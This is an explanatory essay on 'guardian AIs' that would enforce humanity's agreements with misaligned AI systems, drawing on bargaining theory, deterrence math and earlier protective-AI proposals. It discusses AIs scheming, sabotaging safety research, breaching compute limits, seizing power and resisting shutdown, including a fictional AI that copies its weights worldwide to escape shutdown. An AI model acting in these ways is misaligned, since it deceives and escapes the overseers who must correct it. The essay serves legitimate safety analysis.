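# Guardian AIs: using AI systems loyal to humans to enforce other AIs' agreements with humanity

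## What is a guardian AI, and why would agreements with AIs need one?

A guardian AI is an AI system loyal to humans whose task is to detect, deter, stop or punish harmful conduct by other AI systems. The idea comes from a wider discussion of how people could live safely alongside misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from their own. Most work on that problem is about giving AI systems the right goals or restricting what they can do. A smaller literature is about bargaining, in which people offer a misaligned AI something it wants and the AI in exchange behaves in ways people can accept. Such a bargain is of little use if one party can break it without consequence, and guardian AIs are one possible way to enforce it.

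A signatory AI is an AI system that has made an agreement with humans and could break it. A breach is an act by a signatory AI that its agreement forbids. A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside human control and against human interests, whether or not it ever made an agreement. A signatory AI that commits a minor breach and pays a fine has not gone rogue, and most of the rogue AIs that writers on defence have in mind never agreed to anything. Guardian AIs are loyal to humans by definition, but whether developers could build such systems is an open question.

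An AI system might agree to run on no more than a fixed amount of computing power if people guarantee it electricity, maintenance and a yearly budget to spend on harmless goals of its own. When it signs, it benefits from the deal and is weak enough for people to shut it down. Some years later, it might have money, better algorithms and perhaps robots. It could then seize more computing power and people could no longer stop it, so it would have much less reason to keep the agreement.

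### The commitment problem

Political scientists know this difficulty from the study of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight when, under very broad conditions, there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to the costs and risks of war. Part of his answer is that each side keeps some information to itself. Another part is the commitment problem, which Powell (2006) made central in *War as a Commitment Problem*. With no authority above them, states may be unable to bind themselves to an agreement that they will later have an incentive to break.

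In Powell's basic model, one side has probability p of winning everything in a fight, and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize. Fighting is therefore worth p(1−d) to that side, which will accept any peaceful share at least that large. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives figures for a conflict between humans and AIs that fit this model. Each side has an even chance of winning, and war destroys 20 percent of all resources. Each side therefore expects 40 percent from war, so both would do better with an equal split.

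Now suppose the AI's chance of winning later rises to 0.9. Fighting would then be worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent to the AI, so it would no longer accept half. People would have to concede 72 percent to keep the peace, leaving them with 28 percent. If they had foreseen this, they would have preferred to fight at the outset, when fighting was worth 40 percent to them. (This comparison counts only the final division, not what each side enjoys in the meantime.) Both sides would have preferred a permanent equal split to a war, but the AI had no way to bind its stronger future self to one. A rise to 0.6 would not have caused this problem, because fighting would then be worth only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent to the AI, which is less than half. This is why Powell emphasizes large and rapid shifts of power.

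Powell finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks that exploit a first-strike advantage, and in disputes over assets that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. He writes about states and does not discuss AI, but the computing agreement closely resembles this last kind of dispute. The parties are dividing computing power, which also strengthens whoever holds it in later bargaining, so each concession on the quota makes the next demand harder to refuse.

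People also can't just ask the AI whether it still means to keep its word. Fearon showed that when a state loses nothing by making an announcement, it will say whatever wins it the best terms, so its opponent learns nothing. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate without endangering the plans its own estimate depended on. A signatory AI that had outgrown its agreement would have a similar motive to hide that, so people would need evidence of its conduct from another source.

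### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, make the fullest argument that humans and misaligned AIs could still keep the peace. They start from current law, which treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it. A company gains by shutting down or retraining a system whose goals only partly match the company's. A system that can foresee this has reason to stop the company and anyone likely to side with it. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with the following payoffs, with the AI's first in each pair.

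| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The AI scores higher by attacking, whether or not humans attack. If humans attack, it gets 1000 instead of 0, and if they don't, it gets 5000 instead of 3000. The same holds for humans, so both attack and end with 1000 each, though they would have got 3000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order of the numbers matters, and that order depends on the assumption that attackers have an advantage over defenders. The argument concerns AIs of "moderate power", which are too capable for humans to control reliably but not capable enough to be sure of beating humanity.

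They think threats of legal punishment do not help here, because the AI already expects humans to shut it down if they can. They also have little faith in giving AIs only a right not to be deleted. Such a right transfers value from humans to AIs, so humans remain tempted to withdraw it. It is also fragile: if the payoff for a one-sided attack is 3999 instead of 5000, humans cannot give the AI the 1000 it needs to prefer obedience without falling below the 3000 they could have had by leaving it alone.

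Salib and Goldstein recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, which corporations already have. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, and a court could enforce the contract against either side. In their model, each trade gives each party a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each party's total exceeds 5,000, the most that an attack could bring, so peace is worth more to each side than conquest. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a party that expects an attack still does best to attack first. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights early would help persuade AIs that humans intend to trade.

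The calculation ignores discounting, the habit of valuing later gains less than present ones. With a constant discount rate, the total value of all future trades has a ceiling, so adding more trades may not be enough. Salib and Goldstein write that including discounting would in general only raise the number of trades required. But an AI that values each trade at 99.9 percent of the one before can never expect more than 3000 from trading, and for the total to reach 5000, the figure must be at least 99.94 percent. The payoffs are only schematic and trades may follow one another within seconds, so a patient AI could well reach that threshold, but an impatient one, or one with few opportunities to trade, might not.

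### Who enforces once courts cannot?

If humans and AIs signed a contract not to attack each other, and an AI broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case and there might be no plaintiff to bring it. Courts can enforce ordinary bargains because these are small enough for the legal system to survive a breach. Salib and Goldstein do not claim that humans and AIs could keep the peace just by signing a contract.

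The computing agreement falls between the two. A court can deal with a breach such as an AI exceeding its quota by one percent. Salib and Goldstein propose similar legal duties, such as a ban on AIs improving their own capabilities without human oversight and a duty to log how they use computing power. They would set the penalty by how far the violation helped the AI towards a position beyond anyone's control, since the violation may do no immediate harm. But a judgment against an AI takes effect only if somebody can freeze its accounts or switch off its machines. An AI that has used its extra capacity to put its accounts and machines out of reach can ignore the court.

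The incentive to trade may also disappear. According to Salib and Goldstein, an AI could be better than people at every task and still gain by hiring them, provided that its scarcest resource is one people do not need. If chips are scarce, it can pay people to maintain its servers and keep its chips for more valuable work. If energy is scarce, it has reason to take the energy that keeps people alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would achieve nothing with an AI so powerful that it neither fears conflict nor profits from exchange. To delay the arrival of such an AI, they suggest investing in defences, even imperfect ones, since an off-switch that worked only some of the time would still make an attack risky.

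An off-switch needs an operator who notices a breach early enough to use it. Salib and Goldstein observe that even an AI less intelligent than people can copy itself instantly and work around the clock. Human inspectors can do neither, and the case for guardian AIs starts from this mismatch. It goes further than the legal argument, which relies on courts and police to enforce contracts.

AI agents that are willing to break the law can also weaken agreements. Penalties influence an AI only if it cares about what it stands to lose. Salib and Goldstein contrast their approach with the "law-following AI" of Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, who want developers to train AI agents to be motivated from within to obey the law. That idea also matters for agreements between people, because companies and governments act through agents, and increasingly those agents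 may be AI systems. Two AI developers might consider an agreement to share their future profits so that neither has to cut corners on safety. If one of them owns an agent willing to break the law, the agent could pass earnings to that firm's shareholders through channels the other firm cannot trace, or corrupt the court that hears the dispute. The other firm will foresee this and will not sign. It might sign if both firms committed to using only law-following agents and let a neutral inspector check them. An AI entering an agreement with humanity has the same reason to ask what sort of agents, including guardian AIs, will be acting for humanity.

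### What an agreement might contain

The computing agreement is an invented example. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a more detailed deal. A schemer here is a misaligned AI that hides its aims and acts strategically to advance them. The proposal focuses on early schemers, which have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. The AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report the security flaws it knows of. In return, the AI company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until the world was stable and people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

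The AI has reason to accept because it is too weak to seize power and its developer will soon replace it. Its successor may not share its goals and cannot promise it anything, since the successor does not exist yet, but people can make an offer today. Roughly, if total control is worth 100 to the AI and it has a 1 percent chance of getting it, then the gamble is worth about 1. An offer to pay it 5 is worth more than that, even if the AI thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that people will pay.

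This avoids the shift of power that undermines the computing agreement, because the early AI is replaced by a successor before it can become powerful enough to ignore its promise. Redwood Research instead sees people's limited ability to make credible commitments as the main obstacle, and proposes the foundation partly so that the AI need not rely on the company alone. It acknowledges that the AI also has trouble committing itself, particularly to conduct that nobody can check at the time. The AI's delayed payment gives it a stake in a future that humans control, which is some reason to expect it to stay honest. That reason is weaker for any signatory AI that expects to become strong enough to do without humans.

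### How much enforcement is enough?

Guardian AIs could discourage a breach in two ways. The first is deterrence by punishment, which makes the consequences of a breach worse for the signatory AI than those of complying. For example, guardians could cut off the AI's budget if it stole computing power. The second is deterrence by denial, which makes a breach unlikely to succeed. Guardians could do this by securing the data centres so well that an attempt to steal computing power would probably fail.

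For punishment, a short calculation gives the probability required. Let K be the value to the AI of keeping its agreement, B the value of a breach that goes unpunished and P the value of a breach that guardians punish. Let c be the chance that guardians both catch the AI and punish it. A breach is then worth (1−c)B + cP on average, and it does not pay so long as

K ≥ (1−c)B + cP.

Provided that B is greater than P, rearranging gives the deterrence condition:

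c ≥ (B−K)/(B−P).

The chance c is the probability that guardians detect the breach, multiplied by the probability that punishment succeeds if they do. This reasoning follows the economic analysis of crime, for which Salib and Goldstein cite Gary Becker's 1968 work. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Situation | K | B | P | Required c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor bargain for the AI | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.90 |
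| Good bargain for the AI | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Good bargain, with denial reducing the gain from a breach | 60 | 70 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Good bargain, after the AI has grown stronger | 60 | 150 | 0 | 0.60 |

In the first two rows, the better bargain needs less enforcement. Guardians that detect 80 percent of breaches and punish half of those reach a c of 0.40, which is enough to protect the good bargain. To protect the poor bargain, they would need rates of about 95 percent for both detection and punishment, and if they detected only 80 percent of breaches, no punishment rate would be high enough. Generosity towards signatory AIs can therefore partly replace force, but only if the AIs expect to receive what people have promised. If an AI thinks people are only 50 percent likely to honour a bargain worth 60, it will value the bargain at 30, and the required c rises from 0.40 to 0.70. A harsher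 penalty lowers the required c. With P at −100, the poor bargain needs a c of 0.45 instead of 0.90.

The last row is another form of the commitment problem. As the AI grows, B rises, and the guardians must become more effective to maintain the same deterrence. The AI's growth may also make a breach harder to detect and punishment harder to carry out, which would lower c even as the required level rises. How well guardians can keep up depends partly on their capability share, the fraction of total AI capability they hold.

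In Salib and Goldstein's table, an AI that expects humans to attack gets 0 for keeping the peace and 1000 for fighting even when humans fight back. With B at 5000, the condition requires a c of 1.25, which is impossible. This is consistent with their view that threats alone cannot deter. If trade makes K larger than B, the required c is negative, and the AI has no reason to breach even if nobody is watching. Guardian AIs matter between these two cases, when an agreement is worth having but a successful breach would be worth more.

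Even if the condition is met, enforcement may not be worth its cost. Powell describes a separate route to war, in which a state concludes that arming forever to deter an attack would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. People who had to pay for an ever larger force of guardians could reach the same conclusion about an AI that had so far kept its agreement.

The model applies only if the signatory AI weighs consequences, cares about average outcomes and not about risk as such, and has a roughly correct belief about c, since guardians it has never heard of will not deter it. The AI must also be a single actor making a single choice, and guardians must never punish an innocent party. If they did, K would fall and a breach would become more tempting. The single-actor assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. Redwood Research warns that an AI might accept a deal in one conversation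 and fail to act on it in others, or might scheme only in contexts that bring out a scheming persona. Such an AI could break an agreement without ever having compared K with B, in which case raising c would not prevent the breach and guardians would have to rely on denial.

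## What did earlier proposals for a protective AI say?

Writers proposed machines that would protect people from other machines long before anyone suggested making agreements with AIs. Four designs stand out: active shields, the Sysop, the AI Nanny and the night-watchman ASI (artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people). They span about four decades and address different threats. None was meant to police an AI that had signed an agreement with humanity, so applying them to an AI that breaks one extends the original arguments.

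### Active shields

Drexler (1986), in *Engines of Creation*, described machines the size of large molecules that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In his example, each machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, so one machine becomes about 69 billion after ten hours (36 doublings). A hostile or badly designed strain could therefore spread through the environment before people organised a response, a danger that became known as the "grey goo" problem.

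Drexler proposed putting defensive machines in place before dangerous replicators appeared, much as white blood cells circulate in the body before an infection. The machines would recognise the replicators and destroy them. He called this defence an active shield, to distinguish it from a fixed wall. Its powers would be narrow, and its designers were supposed to build in limits that would stop anyone from using it to attack. Drexler hoped that rival powers would develop shields together, since a shield that one country could secretly convert into a weapon would alarm the others.

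Drexler also saw that a shield might fail because it has to withstand anything an intelligent opponent can design, unlike a bridge, which has to withstand the weather and careless drivers. He suggested running both sides of the arms race in the laboratory, with automated design systems inventing attacks and defences, until engineers knew the minimum that a reliable defence required.

A 2004 essay on the website Nanotechnology Now raised another difficulty. Defenders against a very fast attack have to launch at once, without time to check whether the alarm is real, and a mistaken launch could kill millions of people. A computer could decide fast enough, but a software error or a malicious person could then start the disaster. Guardian AIs would face the same choice whenever a breach could succeed within minutes, because taking time to verify the breach would make them less likely to stop it.

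Drexler later came to think that runaway replicators were the wrong thing to fear. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper on safe manufacturing. The Foresight Institute's press release, *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), presented it as a scientific reply to an "overactive fear". In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" but said that advanced nanotechnology still raised serious concerns. He quoted a newspaper report that named powerful non-replicating weapons as the far greater danger. A shield against such weapons is harder to build because the people who make them can study it and look for gaps, whereas a runaway replicator only does what its design allows. A signatory AI planning a breach could also study the shield for gaps.

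### The Sysop

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) considered a much more powerful protector called the Sysop, a superintelligence that would manage all the matter in the solar system roughly as an operating system manages a computer. The name is short for "system operator", the person who administers a shared computer. The paper's subject was "Friendly AI", meaning AI that can plan and act in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them.

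An operating system lets each program use its own memory but blocks it from overwriting another program's. Under a Sysop, people and AIs could likewise do as they wished with their own matter and computing power, but could not use it to violate anyone else's rights. This is an extreme form of deterrence by denial. The Sysop would not need to catch and punish an AI that tried to seize somebody's computers, because it would make the seizure impossible.

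The threat in the scenario was an AI that quickly improved itself far past the human level. Yudkowsky thought it prudent to assume that nobody could forcibly constrain such a system. He also rejected any safety measure that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such a measure might work for a while and then fail completely. No human controller could therefore overrule the protector, and people would have to rely on its goals. Yudkowsky wanted an ideal Friendly AI to act well even if all its programmers had misunderstood what acting well required.

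Yudkowsky knew that builders might define those goals badly. A sceptic could imagine an AI that, when asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, turned the solar system into computing hardware and killed everyone. Yudkowsky replied that people use complicated judgement to recognise this outcome as unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood that judgement might avoid the mistake. But if a Sysop understood it imperfectly, it would apply its error everywhere, and nobody would have the power to correct it.

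*The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post based on an attendee's memory, describes a talk that Yudkowsky gave to an audience of five in about 2001. He proposed a global Sysop with absolute control that would enforce safety and prevent rogue AIs. He has since moved a long way from that position. He later considered what the protector should value, and proposed a specialised AI that would work out a single value system from the values and aspirations of all human beings. More recently he has called for a global ban on superintelligence and warned that building one would kill everyone. Human governments, rather than a Sysop, would have to enforce such a ban.

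### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a protective AI that would delay the singularity, the point at which AI becomes dramatically more capable than people and changes the world faster than they can follow, to give humanity time to understand it better. He doubted that humanity could resolve the dangers of advanced AI without "some form of AI Nanny", and he set out the idea at length in a 2012 article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* He also worried about nanotechnology and synthetic biology, which could put great destructive power into the hands of small groups.

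The Nanny would be somewhat cleverer than people. It would have access to online and physical surveillance systems across the world and would control a large number of robots. It would use these powers to stop anyone developing technology that threatened its mission, including stronger AI. It would also work to end disease and scarcity. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, by which time Goertzel hoped people would know how to build one safely.

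The Nanny's builders would write its goals in advance, and nobody would give it daily orders. Goertzel included several safeguards among those goals. The Nanny would have a strong inhibition against changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would avoid actions that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. It would also listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting its instructions.

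Because the cap on the Nanny's intelligence keeps it from growing quickly, it can stay ahead of other AIs only by holding them back, and one secret project that overtook it could end its protection. The promised handover is also hard to guarantee. After several generations of the Nanny's rule, people would have no independent way to force it to step down, so they would depend on goals that engineers had written long before. This is the commitment problem again, because the Nanny would be too powerful for people to hold it to its promise.

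Goertzel called Yudkowsky's proposals "extremely speculative", even compared with building a Nanny. Goertzel's Nanny needs only modestly superhuman intelligence, while Yudkowsky wanted a system that would keep its good intentions as it repeatedly rewrote itself. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy examined both kinds of scheme in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a broad review of ways to handle artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. They warned that an AI used to restrain others must itself be safe. A Nanny's builders would therefore have to do much of the work on safe design first, so a Nanny cannot replace that work.

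The seriousness of this objection depends on how much easier it is to make a weaker system safe. Engineers can test and correct a modestly superhuman AI more easily than one that far exceeds them. But the Nanny's robots and cameras would make a fault in its goals extremely dangerous, whatever its intelligence. Some of its safeguards also require the same understanding of human values that makes Friendly AI difficult to build. For example, to avoid actions that most people would oppose, the Nanny has to predict how billions of people would judge something they have not heard of.

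### The night-watchman ASI

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* is a more recent proposal by an alignment researcher, who learned afterwards that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been considering a very similar idea in 2022 under almost the same name.

The researcher imagines that countries such as the United States and China are racing to build ASI, and that it will arrive only a year or two after a time when people still make most important decisions without much help from AI. The researcher also assumes that developers have basically learned how to align AIs, but the world would still be dangerous. If many people had access to powerful AIs, a small group could carry out a devastating biological attack. If one country had by far the most powerful AIs, its rivals might start a nuclear war to avoid being at its mercy.

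The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea in political theory that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. In such a state, government protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force and does almost nothing else. The ASI would do the same for relations between countries. It would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary murders to national police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first tell the Russian government that the invasion was bound to fail. If Russia went ahead, the ASI would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

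The watchman would need surveillance to see such threats coming, and the researcher wants it to be as unintrusive as possible. One commenter suggests AI inspectors whose memory can be wiped, so that only a report on the forbidden weapon leaves an inspection. Another replies that people would have little reason to believe a promise to search only for weapons, and that a government with such access would be tempted to use it for other things.

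The greatest threat to the watchman would be another ASI, so the watchman would either prevent training runs that might produce one or audit the new system to make sure it would not do anything the watchman was supposed to prevent. Countries would dislike a permanent ceiling on their own AI, so the watchman would also have a duty to improve itself or build stronger successors. As it became more capable, it could safely allow more capable systems elsewhere. It might fund its improvement by earning money in the world economy.

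This duty comes closest to policing an AI that has signed an agreement. If an AI had agreed to limit its computing power, a watchman could audit the AI's machines and relax the limit as the watchman's own abilities grew. In the original proposal, however, states would decide among themselves what the competing ASIs may do, and the watchman would impose those rules without any bargaining with the ASIs.

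Self-improvement adds another risk, because each new version has to preserve the previous one's duties. If each upgrade had an independent 1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault, the watchman would have only about a 60 percent chance of getting through 50 upgrades without one. Auditing each new version before it took over would improve those odds, if the auditor could understand a system more capable than itself.

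### Who would control the watchman?

The major powers would first negotiate a document setting out the watchman's duties, much as AI developers write specifications for how their models should behave. They would then need a way to verify that engineers had trained the system on the agreed document and had not hidden a backdoor in it. The researcher thinks it is realistic to achieve something about half as good as this, where the powers mostly trust the process but have some doubts.

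The negotiators might have to make unpleasant concessions, such as an exception for Chinese action against Taiwan. The researcher compares this with the bargains over slavery and representation that produced the United States Constitution, when states accepted terms they disliked because they wanted a union. For cases the document did not foresee, a panel of people, perhaps with AI help, could interpret it as a court interprets a statute. The watchman could instead predict what such a panel would decide, or work out a fair bargain that reflected each country's power.

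The watchman would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure fixed at the start. Amending its duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the world's major powers. The document should not name those powers, since the United States and China may no longer be among them a century from now. But somebody would have to decide which countries counted, and military strength, the usual test, would mean much less once the watchman had made invasion impossible. A consensus rule would also let any power that did well under the watchman block its retirement.

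The researcher hopes the arrangement will lock in almost nothing and serve as a transition, during which countries may choose to form a world government. To prevent lock-in, the watchman would block AI-enforced dictatorships and early claims to other parts of the galaxy. It would also stop countries from using extortion in negotiations. Several commenters think these extra duties undermine the narrow mandate. One argues that governments might accept a ban on rogue superintelligence but would be very reluctant to give up invasion as a last resort or everyday hard bargaining.

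### What replaces war as the last resort?

The first commenter on the proposal notes that if the watchman forbids war, something else must decide what happens when countries cannot agree. What a party can get from a negotiation depends on what will happen if the talks fail, which negotiators call its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). Between states, the final alternative today is war, even when nobody wants one.

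For example, suppose in Powell's model of war that two countries are dividing resources in space, that the stronger would win a war with probability 0.7, and that war would destroy 20 percent of the resources. War is then worth 56 percent of the resources to the stronger country and 24 percent to the weaker, so the stronger will accept any peaceful share of at least 56 percent. If the watchman bans war and rules that nobody may use the resources until both countries agree, failed talks leave each side with nothing, and the weaker country can reasonably ask for half. If the watchman instead let the first to arrive keep the resources, the country with the better rockets would have the advantage.

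The stronger country can foresee this when it decides whether to support the watchman, and it may refuse unless the founding document promises it at least 56 percent. A deal is still possible, because peace saves the 20 percent that war would have destroyed, and the two countries can share that gain. But they have to agree on the division at the beginning. The commenter fears this because the proposal was attractive for letting people postpone such questions until they were wiser. The commenter suggests that present ownership without war might serve as the fallback for property on Earth, but space has no owners yet, so it has no such fallback.

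The commenter writes only about states, but the argument also applies to a signatory AI, whose bargaining power may come partly from the damage it could do in a fight. A guardian strong enough to prevent that damage would also remove one of people's reasons for offering the AI good terms, and an AI that expected this would have a motive to oppose the guardian's creation. People would have to fix the AI's fallback terms in advance and find some way to bind the guardian to protect those terms.

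Other commenters ask whether an ASI would add much. One points out that states could already commit themselves by promising joint retaliation against anyone who broke a rule. The commenter thinks they rarely do so because they do not know what they want to commit to, and that they rarely defer to impartial judges either, but allows that an enforcer that never exploited its position could be an important improvement. Another doubts that a watchman could be neutral, because experiments suggest that training an AI in one kind of behaviour also changes its wider values.

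Terms such as "invasion" are also hard to define. One commenter asks whether Chinese police officers going to Taiwan to make arrests would count as one. Another commenter had separately proposed a "Guardian AI", inspired by the novels of Charles Stross, that would intervene only to prevent the creation of other powerful self-improving AIs. The same commenter would add self-replicating weapons to the list, but warns that general peacekeeping is much harder to specify. This is a reason to give a guardian that enforces agreements with AIs a short list of precise prohibitions, such as a computing limit, rather than a general duty to keep the peace.

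### How the designs compare

| Design | One protector or many? | How long would it last? | Whose rules would it enforce? | How strong must it be? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active shields | Many small machines | Indefinitely | A ban on dangerous replicators, ideally with rival states' support | Able to defeat any replicator or weapon it meets |
| Sysop | One | No fixed end | Rights built into its goals, with no agreement needed | In control of all matter and computing |
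| AI Nanny | One | Up to 200 years | Goals that its builders chose | Stronger than any AI it allows to exist |
| Night watchman | One, or several in some versions | Until the major powers retire it | A treaty between states, imposed on other AIs | By far the most capable AI |

Only the night watchman's main job is to enforce an agreement, and the AIs it restrains are not parties to it. The researcher also sketches some weaker versions. Separate systems could handle biological threats, unsafe AI and diplomacy. Alternatively, one system could choose an action, a second could check that it was within the rules, and a third could carry it out. The United States and China could each build a watchman, or a single watchman could rely on diplomacy because no country would give it the forces to do more. In the basic version, though, the watchman keeps the peace easily because it is far ahead of every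 other AI and makes sure it stays ahead.

The Sysop and the Nanny are both assumed to be stronger than everything else, which makes enforcement look simpler than it may be. A protector that strong can stop most breaches outright, so it hardly matters how much a violator would gain by succeeding. But if the protector breaks its own promises, people have no stronger party to turn to. One commenter on the night watchman describes a global body with a monopoly on violence as alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, and would prefer separate watchmen with separate jurisdictions, so that people could move to the one that suited them. Less dominant guardians would be easier to replace if they went wrong, but they would have to protect people without being certain of winning every fight.

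## What share of all AI capability would guardians need?

Guardians that must win every fight need a much larger share of AI capability than guardians that only have to make other AIs expect to lose by breaking an agreement. Nuclear strategists have argued over a similar choice since the 1950s. Minimum deterrence means holding just enough retaliatory power that an attack would do the attacker more harm than good. Superiority means holding enough power to defeat the other side outright, as the Sysop, the AI Nanny and the night watchman all would.

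### Minimum deterrence and superiority in nuclear strategy

In the late 1950s, US Navy leaders argued for a limited force of missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union could not find the submarines, so enough missiles would survive a surprise attack to destroy its main cities. The United States needed only enough missiles to threaten those cities, so it would not need more if the Soviet Union doubled its arsenal. The Air Force wanted a larger force that could also destroy Soviet bombers and missiles before they took off. That force had to grow with the Soviet arsenal, because each new missile was another target.

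France and China built small nuclear forces. French strategists reasoned that France could deter a stronger state if it could do more damage than conquering France was worth. The deterrence condition for guardians works the same way, because a harsher punishment can deter other AIs even if guardians are less likely to impose it.

Supporters of superiority replied that if deterrence failed, a president with only a small force could either destroy the enemy's cities, knowing that the enemy would then destroy American ones, or do nothing. An enemy might guess that the president would do nothing. The main argument against superiority is that a state that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them first.

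Guardians with a minimum deterrent could badly hurt a signatory AI after a breach, perhaps by cutting the power to most of its data centres, but only guardians with superiority could find and shut down every copy. Guardians would find it harder than nuclear states to make credible threats, because most breaches would be small. An AI that exceeded its computing quota by one percent would not expect guardians to black out a continent in response. Guardians relying on minimum deterrence would therefore also need penalties for minor breaches.

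### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

A small guardian force can be enough only if its retaliation works regardless of relative strength, as it might if people could disconnect power stations by hand. Nuclear retaliation works this way, since a warhead destroys a city no matter how many warheads the other side has. But much of what guardians might do depends on relative strength. For example, a guardian that tries to freeze a signatory AI's accounts may fail if the AI is the better hacker.

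An AI can also copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to hard drives around the world in hours, whereas a country needs years to build a missile force. Guardians could easily maintain a survivable force by storing backups in so many places that no surprise attack would destroy them all. A signatory AI could do the same, which makes superiority very hard to achieve. But a stored copy can't do anything until it runs on powered chips, and large data centres are much easier to find than submarines.

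In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a misaligned American AI called Agent-4 faces shutdown and publishes its own weights on every platform it can reach. The United States gets them removed from the major sites, but copies survive elsewhere. The US offers other countries access to its best AI, Elara-3, if they let American auditors search their data centres for Agent-4. More than a dozen countries refuse and run Agent-4 instead. Inspectors searching for Agent-4 would face a problem that nuclear arms inspectors have not, because anyone with enough chips could download a copy.

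Relative strength also changes quickly. Early in the scenario, one American company leads its domestic rivals by a month and China by more than six months. By early November, China is ahead, and by December the United States has narrowly regained the lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a project member, says the sequence feels a bit too fast to him, though similar things often happen in the group's war games. Even at half that speed, guardians could not rely on a year-old estimate of their opponent's strength, though a nuclear power often could.

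### Could people keep their share by copying the AI?

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a reason to think that if guardians had a large share of AI capability, their share would stay large. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was writing about competition for long-term influence, not about agreements or guardians.

His argument starts with an unaligned AI that controls 1 percent of the world's resources, while people with aligned AIs control the other 99 percent. If those people are divided into 99 groups with 1 percent each, every group can have its own AI do something equivalent to whatever the unaligned AI does to gain influence. For example, if the unaligned AI makes money by designing better batteries, the groups' AIs can do the same. All 100 parties have equal resources and equally good strategies, so each should expect about 1 percent of long-run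 influence, and people should expect to keep about 99 percent in total.

The premise that each group can do this is called the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence", meaning money, computing power and other things useful for almost any goal. The name comes from an argument that in some symmetric board games, the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could use it too.

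Copying an unaligned AI's strategy works best when the strategy is to gather resources. Christiano points out that an aligned AI can follow the unaligned AI's business plan exactly and pay the profits into a different account. Copying works less well when a strategy gives influence to others. An AI might prefer trading partners who share its goals, and people can imitate this only if their own goals are at least as common. This means a majority can copy a minority's strategy, but the reverse is not always possible.

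If the assumption held, guardians would not have to be smarter than a signatory AI, and their share would not shrink over time. But the argument is about average outcomes. An AI with 1 percent of expected influence might be certain to keep 1 percent, or it might have a 1 percent chance of taking everything, and the difference would matter a great deal to people choosing how strong to make their guardians.

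Christiano also notes that people could do better than 99 percent, because a majority can stop a minority. Instead of copying the unaligned AI, the 99 groups could agree to shut it down. But people who have made an agreement with the AI have promised not to do this while it complies. They can use their majority to enforce the agreement only after someone discovers a breach, unless they are willing to break it themselves.

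### What Taylor's theorems prove

Christiano's argument draws on two theorems in Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In these games, each of n players chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed prize, and the shares always add up to one. Some unknown fact about the world may also affect the shares. Taylor assumes the game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they swap shares.

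Taylor's first theorem shows that a bare majority can sometimes take almost everything. Suppose each player picks a number from 1 to k, and the players who picked the most popular number divide the prize. A coalition with more than half of the players draws a number at random, and all its members pick it. Each outsider has a one in k chance of picking the same number. If k is 100, the outsiders together can expect at most 1 percent of the prize.

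No strategy can guarantee a minority a substantial share in every symmetric game, so guardians with less than half of all AI capability have no general theorem to rely on. They may still be able to deter a breach, but the argument for that depends on particular facts, such as who controls the power stations.

The second theorem, which underlies strategy-stealing, covers a coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. If the coalition knows the other players' policies, it can secure an expected share of at least (k−1)/k of the prize, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

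For example, suppose 75 guardians face 25 opponents, so k is 4. The guardians divide into three groups of 25, and each group independently chooses its actions with the same probabilities as the opponents. The game is symmetric, so all four groups have the same expected share. The opponents cannot expect more than a quarter, which leaves at least three quarters for the guardians. Setting k at 100 gives Christiano's 99 groups.

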